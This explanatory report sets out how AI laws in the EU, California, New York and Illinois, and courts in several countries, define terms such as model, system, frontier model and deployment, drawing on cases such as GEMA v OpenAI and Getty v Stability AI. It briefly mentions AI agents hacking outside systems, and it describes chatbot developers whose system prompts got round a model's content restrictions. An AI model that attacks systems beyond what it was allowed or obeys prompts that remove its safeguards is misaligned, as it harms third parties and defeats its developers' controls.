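# How statutes and courts define technical terms like model, fine-tuning and deployment

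## Why does it matter how an AI law defines its terms?

Since 2024 the European Union and three US states (California, New York and Illinois) have passed laws that place duties on companies building the most capable AI models. Depending on the law, a company may have to publish a safety plan, test a model for dangerous abilities or report an accident to the government. Each law applies only to certain people who do certain things with certain models, and its definitions determine which. Engineers use words like "model", "developer", "modify" and "deploy" loosely, usually without problems, but a company needs to know exactly what they mean in a statute to tell whether it has any duties under it. For instance, Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state's law did not cover the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's AI agents hacked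 outside systems.

### The laws

The EU AI Act, which regulates AI across the Union, entered into force on 1 August 2024. According to the law firm Cooley, its duties for "general-purpose AI models" (GPAI models), which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, began to apply on 2 August 2025. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026. Another law firm, Wilson Sonsini (2026), puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

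Two shorter documents accompany the Act. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (the "GPAI guidelines"), published on 18 July 2025, explain how the Commission reads the Act's key terms. They are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary set of measures that a company can adopt to show that it complies with the Act. Independent experts submitted the Code on 10 July 2025, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*.

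California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) was the first US state law aimed specifically at frontier AI (Future of Privacy Forum, *California’s SB 53*). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. But the state is still working out how to apply it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) lists which companies to cover among the choices still open.

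New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) became law in December 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes that version as closer to California's law, with some of the same key definitions. Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. According to Wilson Sonsini, it is the first state AI law to require independent audits. Most of it takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to write a safety framework and undergo audits begin a year later.

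### How developers make a large model

A large language model consists of its weights, which are a very long list of numbers, and an architecture, which is the fixed arrangement of calculations that combines those numbers with whatever the user types. The weights start out random, and the output is nonsense until training adjusts them.

In pre-training, the first and usually the most expensive stage, the developer runs a very large body of text, images or audio through the model. With text, the model usually predicts the next fragment of a word. The training software compares each prediction with the actual fragment and adjusts the weights very slightly to reduce the error, repeating this over billions or trillions of examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, estimates that this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds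 of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting "base model" has learned a lot about language and the world but makes a poor assistant.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a much smaller and more specific dataset. The report's example is a general model trained further on a large set of radiological images. Reinforcement learning also starts from an existing model. The model produces answers, human raters or an automatic check grade them, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Automatic checks suit mathematics and programming, where software can verify a result. Reinforcement learning used to take little computing power compared with pre-training, but developers have been scaling it up since late 2024.

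The company that pre-trains a model doesn't have to be the one that fine-tunes or deploys it. Anyone who holds the weights can fine-tune them, and some developers publish theirs for download.

Distillation is a cheaper way to make a capable model. A developer collects the outputs of a strong model and trains a second, usually smaller, model to imitate them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation cannot surpass the best existing models, since it needs one of them as a teacher, but it can spread their abilities to people who could not have paid for the original training.

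Lawmakers who wanted to measure the size of a training effort mostly chose training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, such as one addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal points. (FLOPS, with a capital S, normally means operations per second, which is a speed rather than a total.) The H100 is a widely used Nvidia chip that can do at most about 3.6 × 10^18 operations in an hour, according to the arithmetic in *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* (2026), a guide to compute accounting. At that rate, 100,000 such chips would take about twelve days to do 10^26 operations, the figure in California's law. In practice they would take longer, because chips do not run at their rated speed throughout. A threshold of 10^25 is a tenth as high, so a company whose training compute falls between the two would exceed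 the lower threshold but not California's.

A trained model still needs computing power each time somebody uses it, a process engineers call inference. For a long time, the computing power needed for each answer was a minor concern, but "reasoning" models write out long intermediate steps before they reply, and longer reasoning often produces a better answer. A total of training compute does not include the computing power used for inference.

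Most people use an AI model only as part of an AI system, which combines the model with an interface, tools, filters and other software. In the report's example, GPT-5 is the model and ChatGPT is the system. A developer can offer the system to customers or keep it for its own staff.

### A statute as a chain of conditions

Like most regulatory statutes, the frontier AI laws impose a duty when the model is covered, the person is covered, and the person has done the covered act. If any of these conditions is not met, the duty does not apply, however dangerous the model may be.

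Halden, an invented company, had revenue of $300 million last year. It has trained one language model from scratch, using 2 × 10^26 operations, and is about to sell access to it. The definitions below come from SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy in an archive of AI laws.

A "frontier model" must be a "foundation model" that took more than 10^26 operations to train. A "foundation model" is one that its developer trained on broad data, designed for general output and made adaptable to a wide range of tasks. Halden's model meets both requirements. Halden is a "frontier developer" because it trained the model, but it is not a "large frontier developer", because that class starts above $500 million in revenue for the previous calendar year, counting affiliates. Halden "deploys" the model by selling access to it, because the term covers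 making the model available to a third party for use.

So Halden must publish a transparency report on or before launch day. For a company of its size, the report need only give a website, a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages, the types of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large frontier developer would have to add summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk. It would also have to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" for managing that risk, and regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from its internal use of its models.

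Some duties apply even when a developer doesn't meet every definition in the chain. Every frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, whether or not it has deployed anything. The table shows which duties would still apply to Halden if its facts were different.

| Halden's situation | Transparency report | Incident reports | Framework and internal-use summaries | Civil penalty possible |
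|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300 million revenue, 2 × 10^26 operations, sells access | Short version | Required | No | No |
| Same, but $600 million revenue | Full version | Required | Required | Yes |
| $600 million revenue, model never leaves the company | No | Required | Required | Yes |
| $600 million revenue, sells access, but only 8 × 10^25 operations | No | No | No | No |

The model in the bottom row might be as capable as the others, but Halden would have no duties for it under SB 53 because it doesn't meet the first definition in the chain. In the top row, Halden has duties but doesn't face the civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which applies only to large frontier developers.

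The EU's AI Act also relies on a chain of definitions, but the definitions differ. According to the European Commission's summary, the duties fall on a "provider", roughly whoever develops a GPAI model, or has it developed, and places it on the Union market under its own name. Stricter rules apply to GPAI models "with systemic risk", a class the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Suppose Halden sells its model, trained with 8 × 10^25 operations, in both California and the EU. California's law does not cover the model, but the EU presumes that it belongs to the strictest class. Halden must therefore notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or of learning that the model will meet it.

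### Four kinds of definition

Drafters have several ways to write each link. The simplest to apply is a number, such as 10^26 operations or $500 million in revenue.

Definitions by function describe what a thing does or is for. SB 53 defines "foundation model" this way, by its generality and adaptability, and the EU does the same for "general-purpose AI model". Borderline cases require judgment, since no exact number of tasks makes a "wide range".

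Some statutes define a term by listing what it covers. SB 53 limits "catastrophic risk" to a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incident must also involve a frontier model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft; or evading the control of its developer or user. A disaster that involves none of the three is not a "catastrophic risk" under the Act, however large it is.

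The remaining kind compares a model with the best existing ones. The EU's systemic-risk class essentially covers models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so its membership can change without anyone amending the law.

Statutes mix numerical thresholds with comparisons to other models. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Training compute above 10^25 floating-point operations only creates a presumption that the model meets this test. A provider above the threshold can argue that its model falls short of the most advanced ones, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold that matches them.

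### Certainty and fit

Choosing among these kinds of definition mostly means trading certainty against fit. A definition provides certainty if a company can tell whether the law applies to it, preferably before spending money on training, and it fits if it picks out the models that worried the legislature. SB 53 contains a fair checklist for certainty. When California's Department of Technology recommends changes to the definitions, it must consider whether a developer can know before training that it will be covered, how simple it is to determine coverage, and whether outsiders can verify the result.

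A numerical compute threshold does well on that checklist, at least if everyone counts the same way. Its weakness is that compute is a proxy for danger, and the relation between the two keeps changing. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks these trends, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, a model at the frontier today would have a twenty-fifth of the frontier's compute in two years, but it would still count as exceptional under a fixed threshold. A definition that compares a model with the best current ones keeps up with the frontier automatically. However, it requires a company to know what its rivals' best models can do, and the company's own legal position may change when a rival releases something better.

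A definition can be over-inclusive, covering things that do not pose the risk the law is about, or under-inclusive, leaving out things that do. Maldonado, in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, calls over-inclusion "a compliance tax" on developers whose models pose nothing like a catastrophic risk, and cites a projection that more than 200 notable models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2030. On under-inclusion, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out that the latest models from the Chinese company DeepSeek fell below California's threshold, although US government testing had found them far easier to hijack than comparable American ones. A single threshold can be both over-inclusive and under-inclusive, and raising or lowering it reduces one problem but worsens the other.

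A definition that covers too much is easier to notice than one that covers too little. A company that must file pointless reports knows it and can complain to its legislators. When a law misses a dangerous model, the gap may go unnoticed until something goes wrong, and even then the developer may have no duty to report what happened. Lobbying may therefore correct overly broad definitions faster than overly narrow ones.

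In the findings of SB 53, California's legislature states that it aims to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. It acknowledges that the law may prove too narrow, because these companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, in which case "additional legislation may be needed". The Department of Technology's first recommendations to the legislature on the definitions are due by 1 January 2027, and the legislature would have to pass any change itself.

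## What is a "model", and where does an "AI system" begin?

A frontier AI law applies only if there is a model, yet the EU AI Act does not define "AI model". It defines "AI system" in Article 3(1) and "general-purpose AI model" in Article 3(63), but the second definition uses the term "AI model" without explaining it. The Act comes closest to a definition in Recital 97, part of its explanatory preamble. Under that recital, models are essential components of AI systems but "do not constitute AI systems on their own", because they need further components such as a user interface.

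California's SB 53 defines an "artificial intelligence model" as an "engineered or machine-based system", according to the text reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack. The rest of the wording closely follows the definition of an AI system used by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) traces the EU's definition of an AI system to the OECD as well.

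| Element | OECD, "AI system" (2024) | EU AI Act, "AI system" | SB 53, "artificial intelligence model" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of thing | Machine-based system | Machine-based system | Engineered or machine-based system |
| Autonomy | Varies | Varies | Varies |
| Adapts after deployment | Varies | Possibly | No mention |
| What it does | Infers from its input how to generate outputs | Same | Same |
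| Examples of outputs | Predictions, content, recommendations, decisions | Same | None |
| Effect of the outputs | Can influence physical or virtual environments | Same | Same |

California's SB 53 defines "model" almost as the EU defines "system", but other parts of the statute imply a narrower meaning. A "model weight" is a numerical parameter that training adjusts. The definition of "deploy" includes making a model available for "combination with other software", which makes sense only if the other software is outside the model. "Catastrophic risk" excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

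Suppose Halden, the invented company from the previous section, runs its model as an agent with a web browser and a code execution tool, and the agent breaks into a hospital's network. If the model is only the weights and architecture, Halden could argue that the model produced text and other software carried out the attack. That argument should fail, because the model plainly made a material contribution. The definition could matter more if Halden later adds tools to a model it has already released. SB 53 requires a new transparency report for a substantially modified version of a frontier model. Adding a browser might count as such a modification if the tools are part of the model, but not if the model is only the weights and architecture.

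### How the OECD's meaning shifted

Sun and colleagues found that most official definitions derive from a few OECD documents, which in turn drew on Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. In the textbook, a model is an agent's knowledge of how the world works. For example, it lets a household robot work out that the food in a closed fridge is spoiling. The model makes predictions, and another part of the agent decides what to do.

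The OECD's 2019 report kept that division. It described a model as an "actionable representation" of the system's environment, and a separate component, the "operational logic", as what turns inputs into outputs. In 2022 the OECD simplified its diagram and replaced the label "operational logic" with "AI model", but its written definition still described a model as a representation. A 2024 OECD document describes a model as "a core component of an AI system used to make inferences". It also quotes an international standard that defines a model as a representation, and elsewhere it treats a model as any function from inputs to outputs.

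The newer meaning of "model" suits large language models much better, even though their name comes from language modelling. A pre-trained GPT-3 can reasonably count as a model of the text it learned from. Fine-tuning makes it a better assistant but a worse representation of that text, and people still consider it just as much a model.

The OECD acknowledged that "different interpretations of the word 'model' exist" and stated that its definition of a system deliberately leaves liability aside. That is reasonable in a non-binding document, but it became a problem when legislators used the same vocabulary to assign legal obligations. The OECD revised its definition of a system in 2024 with the EU's draft in mind, and the final AI Act then moved closer to the OECD's wording. The shared wording makes laws easier to compare across countries, but it also gives each of them the same vague boundary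 between a model and a system.

### Parameters plus architecture

Sun and colleagues searched three academic databases for papers from 2012 onwards in which words like "definition" or "taxonomy" appeared within four words of "AI model", "AI system" or a synonym. They found 896 records and included 37 in the final review. They also read over 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents by hand, including Chinese ones. They counted 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms but only 43 of "AI model" and related terms. Official bodies have spent years defining systems and put far less effort into defining models. The exact numbers matter less than this imbalance, because some sources appear in both searches and the academic search covered only English.

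One proposal defines a model as trained parameters and their architecture. It defines a system as one or more models, an interface that receives inputs and delivers outputs, and the configuration that connects these and any other components.

They reached this by turning the OECD's 2024 description into a checklist. A part of the model should be a core component that the system needs for inference, and its parameters should change during training but usually stay fixed after deployment. They then reduced the checklist to two conditions, that the item is a component of the system and that it consists of trained parameters. Architecture fails the second condition, since it isn't trained in the same sense, but they include it because the parameters cannot produce anything without instructions for combining them.

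The table applies the proposal to some items that cause trouble in practice.

| Item | What it is | Part of the model? |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Standing instructions that the operator gives the model before the user's message | No, because it is text |
| Adapter | A small set of extra trained parameters attached to an otherwise unchanged model | Yes |
| Retrieval database | Documents that the system looks up while answering | No, because it holds data |
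| Safety filter | Software that checks inputs or outputs | No if it follows fixed rules; unclear if it is itself a trained network |
| An agent's tools | Software such as a browser or a code runner that the model can call | No, but it is unclear whether they belong to the system |

Most of these answers are easy to apply, which is a large part of the proposal's appeal. A regulator can tell a text file from a set of trained weights without measuring behaviour.

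Safety filters are harder to classify because many are small neural networks, which makes them both system components and sets of trained parameters. Sun and colleagues accordingly list filters as part of the model "in some cases", but they treat output filters as system components when discussing the EU. Their rule for combining trained parts may resolve this. It treats parts as one model if they jointly produce a single inference and cannot do so separately. An adapter is useless without its base model, so the two are one model. A filter that classifies text can run by itself and is better regarded as a second model in the same system.

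Sun and colleagues classify an agent, which combines a model with memory, planning software and tools, as a system, but they leave open whether each tool is part of that system. A calculator that Halden builds into its product seems to be part of Halden's system. A public search engine that the agent visits seems to be outside it, but many tools fall between these two cases.

A more serious objection is that the boundary does not reflect how dangerous a change is. Rewriting a system prompt can drastically change a product's behaviour without altering any of the model's parameters, while an adapter that slightly improves the model's spelling counts as a change to the model. Sun and colleagues do not claim otherwise. They define what the model is and leave aside how much someone must change it before the law should treat it as new. They defend the distinction by arguing that it roughly follows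 the industry's division of labour, in which one company often trains a model and another builds a product around it. They would revise or drop the definition if that stopped being true.

Companies do not use the words consistently. OpenAI published a "Model Card" for GPT-3 but has used "System Card" since GPT-4, and Anthropic made the same change with Claude 3.7. Google DeepMind's "Model Card" for Gemini 3 Pro covers product-level measures such as safety filtering. Sun and colleagues argue that packaging should not affect legal status, so a company that offers a bundle containing a model still owes a model provider's duties. The EU requires providers of the riskiest models to mitigate systemic risks, and its Code of Practice lists input and output filters among the suitable measures. A provider can therefore meet a duty about its model partly by adding components that the narrow definition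 of "model" excludes.

The European Commission has not drawn the line between a model's parts and the rest of the system. In its GPAI guidelines it interprets "model" broadly, but with respect to which stages of development belong to the same model. A model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run and includes any later development by the same provider. The Commission says it takes this approach because techniques such as distillation and merging weights make it hard to tell where one model stops and the next starts.

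### When is a model "general-purpose"?

Most AI models are not general-purpose, so the EU's duties for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models do not apply to them. Under Article 3(63) of the AI Act, a GPAI model "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be built into many kinds of downstream systems or applications. The definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market.

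The Commission decided that it could not list every ability that would make a model general. Instead it set an "indicative criterion" with two parts:

- The model's training compute is greater than 10^23 FLOP.
- The model can generate language, as text or audio, or can generate images or video from text.

The compute figure comes from Recital 98, under which a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data with self-supervision, should count as general. The Commission estimated that training such a model typically takes about 10^23 operations, a hundredth of the Act's threshold for systemic risk. Developers can estimate compute fairly easily, and it combines model size and the amount of data into one number. The Commission concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy for generality.

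The Commission justifies the second part by saying that models that generate language can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that "no other modality confers such a wide range of capabilities". Image and video generators also qualify because they can produce such varied content.

The criterion has exceptions in both directions. A model that meets it is not a GPAI model if, exceptionally, it lacks generality, and a model that fails it is a GPAI model if, exceptionally, it is general. Most of the Commission's examples are models trained with 10^24 FLOP that still fall outside the definition. A speech transcription model generates text and meets both parts of the criterion, but it is too narrow to count, as is a model that writes songs with lyrics. Models that only play chess or simulate the weather fail the language requirement and are also too narrow. The guidelines contain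 no comparable example of a model that fails the criterion but still counts as general.

### ESM3

The company EvolutionaryScale makes ESM3, a family of models for designing proteins. A user supplies part of a protein's amino-acid sequence, three-dimensional structure or biological function, and the model fills in the rest. It comes in versions with 1.4 billion, 7 billion and 98 billion parameters. Anyone can download the smallest, while the larger two are available only through an interface with safety filters.

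*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) argues that the EU should regulate ESM3 like the riskiest general models. Qureshi and colleagues divided a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judged from the model's documentation that ESM3 could make four of them easier. These judgments were subjective, and nobody tested them in a laboratory. Qureshi and colleagues cite Peppin and others (2025), who think current biological tools are unlikely to add much to real-world risk, but answer that making several steps a little easier can still raise the chance that someone completes the whole chain. That is plausible, but it doesn't establish how large the increase is, and materials and a laboratory remain difficult to obtain.

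Even if the risk is substantial, the Act may not reach it. Only a GPAI model can be classified as a GPAI model with systemic risk, so a dangerous model that is not general enough is excluded. The Act's text gives mixed evidence on whether ESM3 is general enough. ESM3 has more than the billion parameters mentioned in Recital 98 and performs several different tasks, such as predicting a protein's structure or inventing a new sequence, but all of them involve proteins. Recital 99 gives models that generate text, audio, images or video as typical examples. However, the drafters evidently considered biology, since Recital 110 refers to lowering the barriers to weapons development, and Annex XIII, which lists criteria for designating systemic-risk models, mentions biological sequences as a type of input and output.

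The guidelines make it less likely that the definition covers ESM3. ESM3 generates amino-acid sequences, and the Commission's explanation of its test strongly suggests that "language" means human language. One of the Commission's examples of a model outside the definition simulates "physical systems", which sounds rather like ESM3.

The smallest version may also fall below the Commission's compute threshold of 10^23 FLOP. Qureshi and colleagues state that it took 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP to train, ten times the threshold, but this figure probably belongs to the largest version. A common estimate for training is six operations per parameter for each token, or small unit of data, that the model processes. With 1.4 billion parameters and the 771 billion tokens that Qureshi and colleagues give, the smallest version would have taken about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP, well below the threshold. If that is right,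 the version that anyone can download fails both parts of the Commission's test.

Qureshi and colleagues propose four remedies. The Commission could read "generality" more broadly, accept ESM3 as a GPAI model and then designate it as posing systemic risk. It could also revise the guidelines by dropping the language requirement or adding a test for generality within a specialised field. The EU legislature could amend the Act to let the Commission designate a dangerous model whether or not it is general. Or the EU could use other laws, for instance by adding biological models to its export-control list. They favour combining designation, which they consider the easiest short-term remedy, with new guidelines.

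Designation looks more feasible than Qureshi and colleagues suggest, because the exception for unusually general models already allows the Commission to look past both the language requirement and the compute threshold. The Commission would still have to accept that a wide range of protein tasks is "a wide range of distinct tasks". Dropping the language requirement alone would probably leave out the small version of ESM3, because of its compute. A test for generality within a field could also cover weather models, which perform several tasks within their field but which nobody is proposing to treat as a weapons risk. Amending the Act would take longest, but it fits the concern best, because Qureshi and colleagues are worried about what ESM3 can do with proteins rather than how general it is.

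### AlienChat

A criminal case in China shows why the boundary between model and system can matter. AlienChat was a companion chatbot launched in 2023. According to Yicai Global's *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial*, its two developers connected it to language models from abroad and wrote system prompts that bypassed the models' restrictions on sexual content. The Yangtse Evening Post (扬子晚报) article *“国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判* (2026) reports that the app had about 24,000 paying users and took in 3.63 million yuan in membership fees. It also reports that police examiners sampled 12,495 chats from 150 paying users and judged 3,618 of them obscene.

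The developers argued that the language model, which other people had made, could already produce such text. Under the definition Sun and colleagues propose, they were right that they had not changed the model. The Shanghai trial court nevertheless convicted them in September 2025 of producing obscene material for profit, largely because of the system prompts. It sentenced one to four years in prison and the other to eighteen months. Sun and colleagues think their definition supports the same outcome, because if the model stayed the same, the developers' additions explain why the app produced explicit content so regularly.

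The courts and prosecutors found it harder to name the offence. In *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判，罪名微调、刑期不变*, 刘 (2026) reported for the Beijing News that prosecutors had charged the developers with disseminating obscene material, but the trial court convicted them of producing it. On 3 December 2026 the appeal court changed the offence to "producing and disseminating" and left the sentences unchanged.

A court in Yuyao, in Zhejiang province, used the technical vocabulary much more loosely. Six defendants had rewritten system prompts, set up character profiles and added an image generator to make a pornographic chatbot. According to the Legal Daily (法治日报) report *“训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (2026), the judge described this as "training" a general tool into a criminal one. An engineer would not call writing a prompt training, because it doesn't change the model's parameters. The conviction did not depend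 on this word, however, and the court reasoned that the defendants had substantial control over the output because users chose characters and typed requests only within a framework the defendants had built.

Neither court was applying an AI statute, and the offence does not depend on who modified a model. The loose usage would matter under a law that made duties depend on that. If a court treated prompt-writing as training, it might impose a model provider's duties on thousands of companies that only write instructions for someone else's model. If it followed Sun and colleagues instead, it would find that a company like the one behind AlienChat had no duties as a model provider, and any duties would have to come from the rules on systems.

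### The Italian order against ChatGPT

In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered a temporary halt to ChatGPT in Italy under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. One of its concerns was that OpenAI had no proper legal basis for using personal data to train the underlying model. OpenAI restored the service at the end of April after adding notices and ways for people to exercise their rights.

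Those changes affected the service, but the data at issue had already shaped the model's parameters, and OpenAI did not publicly clarify whether it had removed or isolated any of it. The Garante's order therefore changed the system, although part of its complaint concerned the model. Wery (2023), in *ChatGPT interdit en Italie*, criticised the order as thinly reasoned and thought it missed the fundamental questions AI raises under the GDPR.

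One company controlled both the model and the chatbot, so the Garante was at least dealing with the right company. A separate firm running the chatbot could have complied with an order about notices or stored conversations, but it could not have undone the training. Sun and colleagues suggest sorting such disputes by where the data is. Complaints about training data would concern the model and its maker, and complaints about data that the service collects or looks up would concern the system and its operator. This identifies who can comply, but it doesn't help much if the maker cannot remove the data either.

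The Garante later fined OpenAI €15 million, in part for training on users' personal data without first identifying a legal basis (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body*, 2024). The Court of Rome annulled the fine on 18 March 2026. According to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15m fine*, the ruling rests almost entirely on a procedural point about the Garante's authority once OpenAI had an establishment in Ireland. A Cross-Border Data Forum commentary called the underlying findings "difficult to contest on the merits", but the judgment settles little about personal data inside a trained model.

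A US settlement with the facial recognition company Clearview AI treated the company's algorithm separately from its database. Clearview had converted billions of scraped photographs into numerical "faceprints" and used an algorithm to match new images against them. Sun and colleagues report that the settlement barred the company from giving most private entities access to the faceprint database but left it free to sell the algorithm alone.

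## Have courts treated a trained model as a copy, a program or a product?

The Clearview settlement could treat the algorithm and the faceprints separately because the company kept the faceprints in a database. A generative model has no such database, so photographers and songwriters have asked courts to decide whether the weights contain copies of their work. Other courts have had to decide whether a neural network is a computer program and whether a chatbot is a product. The legal terms in nearly all these cases are decades older than the technology.

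### Getty Images v Stability AI

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI in London for allegedly scraping millions of its pictures to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped most of its copyright case before closing submissions. It had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom, and Stability had blocked the prompts behind the allegedly infringing pictures. That left a claim that the model itself was an illegal import.

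The Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 prohibits importing or distributing an "article" that the importer has reason to believe is an "infringing copy". Under section 27, an article made abroad can be an infringing copy if making it in the UK "would have constituted an infringement". Getty argued that Stable Diffusion met this definition because Stability had copied the photographs to train it.

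In *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), the High Court of Justice first considered whether weights can be an "article". The judge, Joanna Smith, rejected Stability's argument that an article must be a physical object. The Act treats storing a work "in any medium by electronic means" as copying, and people now store copies in the cloud. English courts normally apply a statute to technology that did not exist when Parliament passed it, under the "always speaking" principle. Limiting "article" to physical objects would have left copyright owners unprotected whenever someone traded electronic copies online.

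Getty lost on the second term, "infringing copy". It relied on the literal wording of section 27, which requires only that making the article infringed copyright. Smith held that an infringing copy must also be a copy, at least briefly. In *Sony v Ball* (2004), a memory chip was an infringing copy only for the fraction of a second it held copied data. Stable Diffusion's weights had never held a Getty photograph. Stability's computers stored copies during training, and exposure to them changed the weights, but the finished weights were "purely the product of the patterns and features" learnt.

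The technical experts agreed that the weights do not directly store the training images. One expert, Professor Brox, compared a training dataset of about 220 terabytes with a weights file of 3.44 gigabytes, roughly 64,000 times smaller. The model therefore cannot store all its training images, but the comparison does not rule out that it stores a few. The experts also agreed that Stable Diffusion can produce nearly identical versions of some training images, which engineers call memorisation. This probably happens mainly because the same picture appears many times in the training data. However, Getty did not claim that the model had memorised any of its photographs, and there was no evidence that it had. A claimant with such evidence would have a much stronger case under the same statute.

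Smith also explained that if the weights had been an infringing copy, downloading them to a computer in the UK would have counted as importing them. British users may have downloaded them millions of times. Using Stability's hosted service, DreamStudio, would not have counted, because the model stays on servers abroad and the user never receives a copy.

In a short ruling on 16 December 2025 (*Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*), Smith gave Getty permission to appeal. She called the meaning of "infringing copy" a pure question of law on which reasonable lawyers may differ, and noted that no court had previously considered it for an AI model. The law firm Burges Salmon says a key question is whether a model must store a copy of a work to count as an infringing copy. In 2026, the law firm Pinsent Masons reported that the case was about to reach the Court of Appeal (*Why Getty’s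 appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*).

### GEMA v OpenAI

One week after the London judgment, a German court found that a model did contain copies. GEMA, which manages the rights of German composers, lyricists and music publishers, had sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine songs, including Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer" and Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken". OpenAI had trained GPT-4 and GPT-4o on these lyrics.

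GEMA's lawyers simply asked ChatGPT for each song's lyrics, chorus or first verse. In some tests, they used custom agents told to act as experts on lyrics. They had switched off web search, so the text had to come from the model. ChatGPT returned lyrics that differed somewhat from the originals.

German copyright law gives authors control over the reproduction of their works, and the EU directive behind it covers reproduction by any means and in any form. In *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), the Munich Regional Court (LG München I) held that memorised lyrics are reproductions inside the model. According to PwC's *LG München*, a summary of the judgment, the court considered the lyrics too long and complex for ChatGPT to have produced them by chance. It was enough that the parameters held the lyrics, even scattered and stored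 as probabilities, and that a user could make them readable again. GEMA did not have to show where in the weights a lyric was.

GEMA separated the model from the rest of the system more carefully than most litigants do. It used "memorisation" for the state of the model and "regurgitation" for the text that the chatbot displays. It also argued that the model only calculates a probability for each possible next token, and separate software then picks one with some randomness. According to GEMA, the same input therefore always produces the same probabilities, and any variation in ChatGPT's answers comes from that software. The court's order also contains one prohibition on reproducing the lyrics in the models and another on reproducing them in the chatbot's answers.

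German law allows some copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of material. The court accepted that this exception covers copies made to prepare training data, but not memorised copies in the model. PwC explains that the exception is based on the assumption that mining only extracts information and doesn't reduce authors' ability to earn money from their works. Extending it to memorised lyrics would have left authors without payment and made them bear a risk that OpenAI alone had created.

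The court also held OpenAI responsible for the answers because the prompts were simple. A user who deliberately provokes an infringing answer may be responsible instead. OpenAI must stop the infringements, disclose its revenue from them and pay damages, and each further violation could cost up to €250,000. According to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, the ban on storage applies to infrastructure in Germany. The court could impose this ban because OpenAI ran its models partly on German servers.

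The judgment concerns only nine lyrics and is not final, as the European Audiovisual Observatory pointed out. An appeal is before the Higher Regional Court in Munich. In July 2026 GEMA also won a case in the Regional Court against Suno, whose AI generates music. According to Tageblatt's *Gericht stärkt Urheberrechte gegen KI-Musikfirma Suno* (2026), a central question in that case is whether the AI stores the songs. Suno may no longer use certain songs (n-tv, *KI-Musikfirma Suno darf bestimmte Songs nicht mehr nutzen*, 2026) and must pay damages (Rath, *Klage der Gema*, 2026).

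The EU's Court of Justice may settle the question for every member state. The Munich court mentioned a pending Hungarian case, C-250/25, which raises similar questions of interpretation. An adviser to the EU court has suggested that Google could be liable for Gemini responses that infringe copyright, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. Such liability would not by itself establish that the model contains a copy.

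### Kadrey v Meta and Andersen v Stability AI

Two judges of the same federal court in California have also reached different results. In *Kadrey v Meta*, authors argued that Meta's LLaMA language models were themselves infringing "derivative works" of their books. US copyright law defines a derivative work as one based on an existing work, such as a translation or any other work that recasts, transforms or adapts the original. In November 2023 Judge Vince Chhabria dismissed the claim as "nonsensical" because he saw no way to understand the models as a recasting or adaptation of any of the books.

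The rest of the case continued, and in June 2025 Chhabria ruled that Meta's use of the books for training was fair use on the evidence before him. By then there was evidence that Llama would not produce more than about 50 words and punctuation marks from any of the authors' books, even with prompts designed to extract training data.

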